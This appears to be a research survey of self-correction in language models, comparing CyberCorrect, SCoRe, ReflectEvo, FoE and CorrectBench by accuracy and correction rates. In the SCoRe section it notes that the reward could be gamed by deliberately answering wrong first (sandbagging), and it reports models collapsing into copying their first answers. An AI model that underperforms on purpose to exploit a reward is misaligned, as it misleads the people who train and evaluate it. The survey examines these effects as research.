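Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a revision makes things worse. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) includes rollback in a revision loop for GPT-4. An error detector combines three signals: the agreement among five fresh solutions, the model's stated confidence in each step, and its assessment of whether each step follows from the last. The detector produces a severity score between zero and one and a guess at the type of error, which determines the wording of the next prompt. If the score rises by more than 0.1 after a revision, the system restores the previous version.

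The test set contained 440 reasoning tasks. The values of κ compare each method's errors with those of GPT-4 without correction.

| Method | Accuracy | κ | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | – | 1.0 |
| Vote among five answers | 67.5% | 0.78 | 5.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 73.6% | 0.63 | 6.2 |
| CyberCorrect without the detector | 72.4% | 0.66 | – |
| CyberCorrect without rollback | 77.1% | 0.55 | – |
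| CyberCorrect, reduced version | 77.9% | 0.53 | 7.3 |
| CyberCorrect, full version | 79.8% | 0.49 | 14.7 |

Rollback accounts for only 2.7 of the 21.4 points gained. The detector accounts for 7.4, but it also samples the five fresh solutions, so removing it removes many of the extra calls along with the diagnosis. No competing method used close to 14.7 calls, and a vote among 15 answers would have been the obvious comparison. The reduced version kept most of the gain with half the calls, which is some evidence that the extra calls don't fully explain the gain.

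The tasks also suited the method, since most contained a planted error of one of the three types that the detector looks for. On two public benchmarks, MATH and StrategyQA, the method's lead over Chain-of-Verification shrank from 6.2 points to 3.2.

CyberCorrect has no outside check. It computes its severity score from the model's own signals, and the score matched human ratings fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71). The reported 41 percent drop in "overshoot", or harmful revision, was calculated from the same score, so it does not measure how many right answers became wrong. If the model confidently replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the score may fall, and rollback will then leave the wrong answer in place.

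## Models trained to check their own work

Training changes the model itself, whereas CyberCorrect and similar systems only control what happens to its revisions. The experiments of 2023 did not settle whether self-review fails because a prompt is a weak way to elicit it or because the models of that time had never learned to do it. If the cause was lack of training, a model that has practised revising should reach a κ below one without anyone checking its answers.

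The trainers use an answer key to decide which revisions to reward. The model works without the key after training, so its revisions still meet the definition of intrinsic self-correction.

### Why imitating corrections teaches little

The obvious way to train a model to correct itself is to use examples of mistakes followed by their corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash before proposing their own method. They had the model answer many problems from MATH and revise its answers, then used the results in two ways. STaR kept only the cases in which the model had corrected a wrong answer, and trained the model to reproduce them. Pair-SFT paired wrong answers with right ones. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to keep answers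 that were already right.

The table shows the effect of one review on answers to 500 test problems. Kumar and colleagues report corrections and corruptions as shares of all problems, and the table converts those shares to c and d. The last row shows their own method, SCoRe.

| Training | Accuracy before review | After review | c | d | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 1.24 |
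| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% | 1.32 |
| STaR, with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.99 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 0.96 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 0.89 |

Training with STaR alone made the model change right answers to wrong ones more often, probably because every training example replaced a wrong answer with a different one. Adding examples in which both answers were right prevented most of these errors but also halved the correction rate. Plain Pair-SFT had the best of the four imitation results, with 27 wrong answers corrected and 18 right answers made wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

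Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for these results. The first is distribution shift. The examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. On code, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8 percent of another model's faulty programs after Pair-SFT, up from 47.3 percent, but reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

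The second reason is behavior collapse. A model can do well on the training examples by writing the best first answer it can and then repeating it. After fine-tuning, the models often made no edits in the second attempt.

Reinforcement learning can still lead to this collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct second answer, both answers improved together and the gap between them stayed about the same. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by learning to correct mistakes or by getting the first answer right and copying it, and copying is apparently easier to learn.

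### Rewarding improvement over two attempts

SCoRe trains a model in two stages to discourage it from copying its first answer. The first stage rewards correct second answers and penalizes first answers that drift from the original model's. The model therefore keeps making its usual mistakes on the first attempt and has something to correct on the second.

The second stage rewards both attempts. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt also receives a bonus of

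B · (r₂ − r₁)

where B is a positive constant, ideally above one. With B at 2, the rewards for the two attempts add up as follows:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Changing a right answer to a wrong one is now the worst outcome. But a model could raise its total by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign that this happened, since first answers were right 60.0 percent of the time with or without the bonus in training.

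In one published example, the task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, if n leaves a remainder of 2. The trained model first multiplied 4 · 6 · 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On review, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, before multiplying. The product was then 24, which gave the correct remainder of 3.

The κ of 0.89 comes from 29 wrong answers corrected and 7 right answers spoiled, a split too lopsided to be chance. Kumar and colleagues report an improvement of 15.6 percentage points, from a loss of 11.2 points in the untrained model to a gain of 4.4. As with ProCo, most of the improvement (14.4 points) came from the model spoiling fewer right answers.

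The 15.6-point improvement is also measured against a low baseline. The review prompt began by telling the model that there "might be an error in the solution above", and the untrained model's accuracy fell sharply with that prompt. With the prompts from *Self-Refine*, the same model lost only one point, and the improvement over that baseline is 5.4 points.

Ordinary training for right answers did not teach the model to review its work. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single answers only, first-attempt accuracy reached 61.8 percent, but a review lowered it to 59.4 percent (κ = 1.06). The comparison that matters most to a user is between SCoRe's final accuracy of 64.4 percent with two calls and the ordinarily trained model's 61.8 percent with one.

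Revising answers improved accuracy more than generating additional independent answers to vote on. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 first answers and 16 revisions of them raised it by 10.5 points. In a similar comparison in 2023, multi-agent debate did not beat a majority vote.

The method also worked on code. After training on MBPP, Gemini 1.0 Pro raised its HumanEval accuracy from 52.4 to 64.6 percent by reviewing its answers once (κ = 0.74), while the untrained model went from 53.7 to 56.7 percent (κ = 0.94). These results cover one round of revision because Kumar and colleagues did not train for more. If the rates on MATH held over many rounds, the error rate would fall from 40 to about 14 percent, but Kumar and colleagues warn that later rounds may be less effective.

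A 2024 model could learn to revise with a κ below one, so the failure was not inherent to language models. The gain was modest, however, and required a reward designed for the purpose.

### Training on written reflections

SCoRe rewards the revised answer regardless of how the model reached it. In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models on the reflections themselves. The models wrote about 460,000 reflections, in each of which a model diagnosed a wrong answer and planned a better one. One kind of training taught a model to imitate the reflections that led to a right answer, along with the answer. Another, preference training, used pairs of reflections on the same mistake, one successful and one failed, and made the model more likely to produce the successful one.

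Only answers that the key marked wrong went back for revision, so d is zero by design and the experiment measures c alone. These are the correction rates for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Questions | Second try, no reflection | Reflection prompt | Imitation | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench (mixed reasoning) | 23% | 21% | 53% | 40% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 12% | 9% | 19% | 17% |
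| MATH | 1% | 2% | 11% | 1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 22% | 24% | 2% | 28% |

Asking the untrained model to reflect was hardly better than letting it try again, and sometimes worse. Training helped much more, but unevenly. Imitation training more than doubled the correction rate on BIG-bench but almost eliminated corrections in programming.

Reflection may explain less of even the good results than it seems to. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on BIG-bench questions and answers with no reflections, it got 61.6 percent right on the first try. The model trained to imitate reflections reached 71.2 percent, but it got a second try whenever an answer key showed that its first answer was wrong. On LogiQA, where each question has four options, picking at random from the other three would correct 33 percent of the errors, and none of the training methods reached that rate.

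### Prompting and training on failed tool calls

Su and colleagues compared prompting and training most directly, using Llama 3.1 8B and calls to software tools. They broke correct calls, for example by corrupting the arguments or substituting the wrong tool, and had a language model write the error message that would follow. The model under test received the broken call and the message, and had to diagnose the problem and issue a working call.

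The dataset had about 5,000 such cases for training and 1,000 for testing. In the reinforcement learning, the main reward required the new call to match the original's tool and arguments. A smaller part of the reward depended on how closely the diagnosis resembled one that human editors had approved.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Repaired at the first try | Within three tries | Within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
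| Untreated | 0.7% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Reflection prompt | 1.5% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| Supervised training | 3.2% | 12.4% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 20.5% | 26.4% |

The prompt doubled the repair rate, and reinforcement learning multiplied it by almost seven. The two kinds of training differ by only about 15 cases on the first try, which could be chance. Within five tries they differ by about 95 cases, which is much harder to explain as chance.

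The columns are inconsistent if the tries were independent and each had the same chance of success. At 0.7 percent per try, three tries could succeed at most 2.1 percent of the time, not 5.1 percent. The other rows have the same problem. Later tries may have used different settings or had access to the earlier ones, so the first column is the safest measure of a single repair.

All of these rates are low. Even after the best training, more than 95 percent of the broken calls stayed broken after the first try, for a κ of about 0.95. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, repaired 9.6 percent with no special training, twice as many as the trained Llama, so using a better model helped more here than training a weak one.

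Every case began with a failed call, so the test could not show whether training led the model to change calls that were already right. The model also received an error message, so it was correcting its calls with outside feedback. Results on BFCL v3, a separate benchmark of whole conversations with tools, are somewhat reassuring because nobody had broken the calls beforehand. Training raised Llama's score there from 5.1 to 7.1 percent and Qwen3 4B's from 16.3 to 20.8 percent.

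### False alarms and the decision to keep checking

A model that can learn to check its work can also learn to skip the check. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied when each happens, using networks with only 1, 4 or 16 million parameters. The networks, which used no natural language, solved multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles step by step and labeled each step right or wrong. If a network labeled a step wrong, it discarded the step and tried again.

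Suppose each proposed step is right with probability q, and the checker flags wrong steps with probability h and right ones with probability f. Among the steps it accepts, the share that are right is

q(1 − f) / [q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − h)]

This is higher than q whenever h is greater than f, so with unlimited retries, checking helps as long as the checker does better than chance. Yu and colleagues prove this for simplified problems in which a wrong step can never lead to a right answer. The requirement is much weaker than the one for a single review because each replacement must also pass the check.

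If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting each step right, it has an 11 percent chance of solving a ten-step problem without a mistake. Suppose it checks each step and retries the ones it rejects. If the checker misses 10 percent of wrong steps and rejects 10 percent of right ones, the chance rises to 76 percent, and the problem takes an average of 13.5 attempted steps. If the checker instead rejects 40 percent of right steps, the chance is still 66 percent, but the average rises to 20 attempted steps. In theory, then, false alarms slow the model down more than they reduce its accuracy.

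False alarms did more harm in the experiments than the theorem predicts. When multiplying numbers of six to eight digits, the smallest network rejected 37.6 percent of correct steps and missed only 3.8 percent of wrong ones. Checking should have helped at those rates, but it lowered accuracy from 52.7 to 44.6 percent. The network had a limited number of steps in which to check and retry. It is also likely to reject the kinds of steps it does poorly, so its retries are wrong more often than its average attempt. Yu and colleagues show that this lowers the tolerable rate of false alarms.

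They then tested how false alarms affect learning. A 4-million-parameter network could choose whether to check each step, but they replaced its verdicts with correct ones and added random errors at fixed rates. With misses held at 10 percent, the network was checking 59.8 percent of its steps after reinforcement learning when the false alarm rate was 10 percent, but had stopped checking altogether when it was 40 percent. The experiment did not vary misses, so their effect on this choice is known only from the theory, which predicts that they lower accuracy but also save steps.

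Reinforcement learning made the network more lenient in checking its work when its own verdicts affected the outcome. In one 4-million-parameter network, false alarms (correct work rejected) on the harder multiplications fell from 23.6 to 1.8 percent, while misses (errors accepted) rose from 2.4 to 55.5 percent. Accuracy with checking rose from 62.2 to 77.0 percent, but mostly because the network had learned to multiply better. Accuracy without checking rose even more, from 56.9 to 73.6 percent.

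Learning to check can also improve first answers. Training the smallest network to label steps raised its accuracy on the harder multiplications from 2.0 to 52.7 percent, even with checking switched off. A similar effect may partly explain why Gemini's first answers became more accurate under SCoRe. But the multiplication networks are thousands of times smaller than a chatbot, and their one-word verdicts are much simpler than written critiques.

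### Second solutions inside a chain of reasoning

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and these models often check their work or solve the problem a second way before they answer. This checking differs from a review prompt in ways that matter for κ, since the model chooses when to check and no user has hinted at a mistake. If the model changes a correct solution to a wrong one before answering, the error lowers the accuracy of its first visible answer and is not counted in the κ of a later review.

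Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, looked for this hidden damage. The title stands for "Forest of Errors". They split the reasoning of five open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, into a first solution and the later ones, and marked both on problems from AIME 2025 and GPQA. Their table leaves out the cases in which both were right. These are three of its ten rows, with c and κ added:

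| Model and questions | Right, then wrong | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right | c | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 13.0% | 79.9% | 7.1% | 8% | 1.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 15.5% | 79.1% | 5.4% | 6% | 1.12 |
| Llama 70B (distilled), GPQA | 21.2% | 77.9% | 0.9% | 1% | 1.26 |

All ten rows have a κ above one. Jiang and colleagues write that later solutions fail to fix a wrong first one 75 to 83 percent of the time, but those percentages are shares of the whole table. As a share of the wrong first solutions, the failure rate is 92 to 99 percent. For the same reason, their figure of 21.2 percent is not the chance of spoiling a right solution, and d cannot be calculated without the missing cases.

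The table compares solutions rather than final answers, and a model that writes a bad second solution can still choose the first one as its answer, so a κ of 1.26 here does not mean that the final answers had 26 percent more errors.

They also tried to count individual errors. Qwen3-8B's first solutions to AIME 2025 problems averaged 6.9 separate groups of errors, each stemming from one original mistake, while its later solutions averaged 8.1. But other language models labeled the errors, apparently by a strict standard. Even on GSM8K's grade-school problems, the averages imply about two errors per first solution, although models of this size get most of those problems right. The difference between first and later solutions is therefore more believable than the totals.

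The clearest result comes from an experiment in which researchers interrupted Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal that it had made an early error. During the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1 percent of the time. During later solutions, it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic 64.2 percent of the time and refused to correct anything 31.1 percent of the time, leaving about 5 percent for true corrections. A check seems most useful before the model has built a full solution on the mistake. That fits the contextual drag Cheng and colleagues found with wrong drafts.

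Jiang and colleagues built on this finding with a method that intervenes at uncertain points in the first solution and cuts off the later ones. It used 38 to 70 percent fewer tokens and raised accuracy by up to 19 percent. Because the method combines two changes, the accuracy gain can't be attributed only to cutting off the later solutions.

### Review prompts added to stronger models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench, using about 100 questions from each of seven sets. One of the methods is the plain review prompt from Kim and colleagues. The table compares that prompt with a single answer for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Tie and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because its developers trained it on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

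| Questions | GPT-4o, single answer | With review | κ | DeepSeek-V3, single answer | With review | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 89.2% | 91.8% | 0.75 | 89.3% | 84.6% | 1.44 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.7% | 81.7% | 0.94 | 83.4% | 73.7% | 1.58 |
| GPQA | 22.5% | 18.1% | 1.06 | 31.4% | 27.2% | 1.06 |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 95.5% | 0.50 | 95.1% | 95.4% | 0.95 |
| AQuA | 65.8% | 71.2% | 0.84 | 74.8% | 69.9% | 1.20 |
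| MATH | 69.5% | 77.8% | 0.73 | 85.0% | 86.1% | 0.93 |
| HumanEval | 77.0% | 81.3% | 0.81 | 91.7% | 89.3% | 1.28 |

Review appears to help GPT-4o on six of the seven sets and to hurt DeepSeek-V3 on five. Tie and colleagues conclude that models with built-in checking gain little from more of it. Their evidence is thin, because they tested the correction methods on only one other model of this class, QwQ-32B, whose accuracy fell on four sets and rose on three. QwQ's single answers scored 63.4 percent on GSM8K, far below the 81.6 percent of Llama 3.1 8B. Many of its failures were therefore probably unreadable answers rather than wrong ones.

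The review procedure also had a better first prompt, which told the model to think step by step. The prompt used for the single answers in the table did not include that instruction. When Tie and colleagues tested step-by-step prompting separately on GSM8K, it scored 97.8 percent with GPT-4o and 98.1 percent with DeepSeek-V3, both higher than the scores after review. GPT-4o's apparent gain on that set looks like another case of a weak first prompt.

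The GPQA scores are odd too. Averaged over the models, single answers scored 18.6 percent on four-option questions, where guessing would average 25 percent. Some correction methods then raised GPQA scores by around 20 points, perhaps partly by recovering answers that the first prompt had lost.

Tie and colleagues measured corrections and corruptions separately for one ordinary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Chain-of-Verification on HotpotQA, it corrected 52.1 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled 6.7 percent of its right ones. At those rates, corrections and corruptions cancel out when the starting accuracy is 88.6 percent. Claude started at 88.3 percent and gained 0.2 points, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The gain was small despite the high correction rate because the model was already so accurate.

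The same arithmetic applies to reasoning models, but a review probably corrects a smaller share of their wrong answers (c), because they have already caught their easier mistakes. Whether the review helps then depends mostly on the share of right answers it makes wrong (d), and training a model to give right answers does not guarantee a low d. The single-answer version of SCoRe showed this in 2024, and so did o1-preview, which lost accuracy when asked if it was sure.

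In the newest models with measured rates, the share of right answers changed to wrong ones after review ranges from close to zero in Gemini 3 Pro to more than half in GPT-5.2. A plain request to review can therefore still introduce errors in models released two years after the first experiments, and a model's release date is a poor predictor of whether it will.

These models are all older than the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 families, and their rates are a poor guide to how the newer ones behave. A practical way to test a new model is to run a paired audit with the intended prompt and a few hundred of the intended questions, or more if the model is very accurate.
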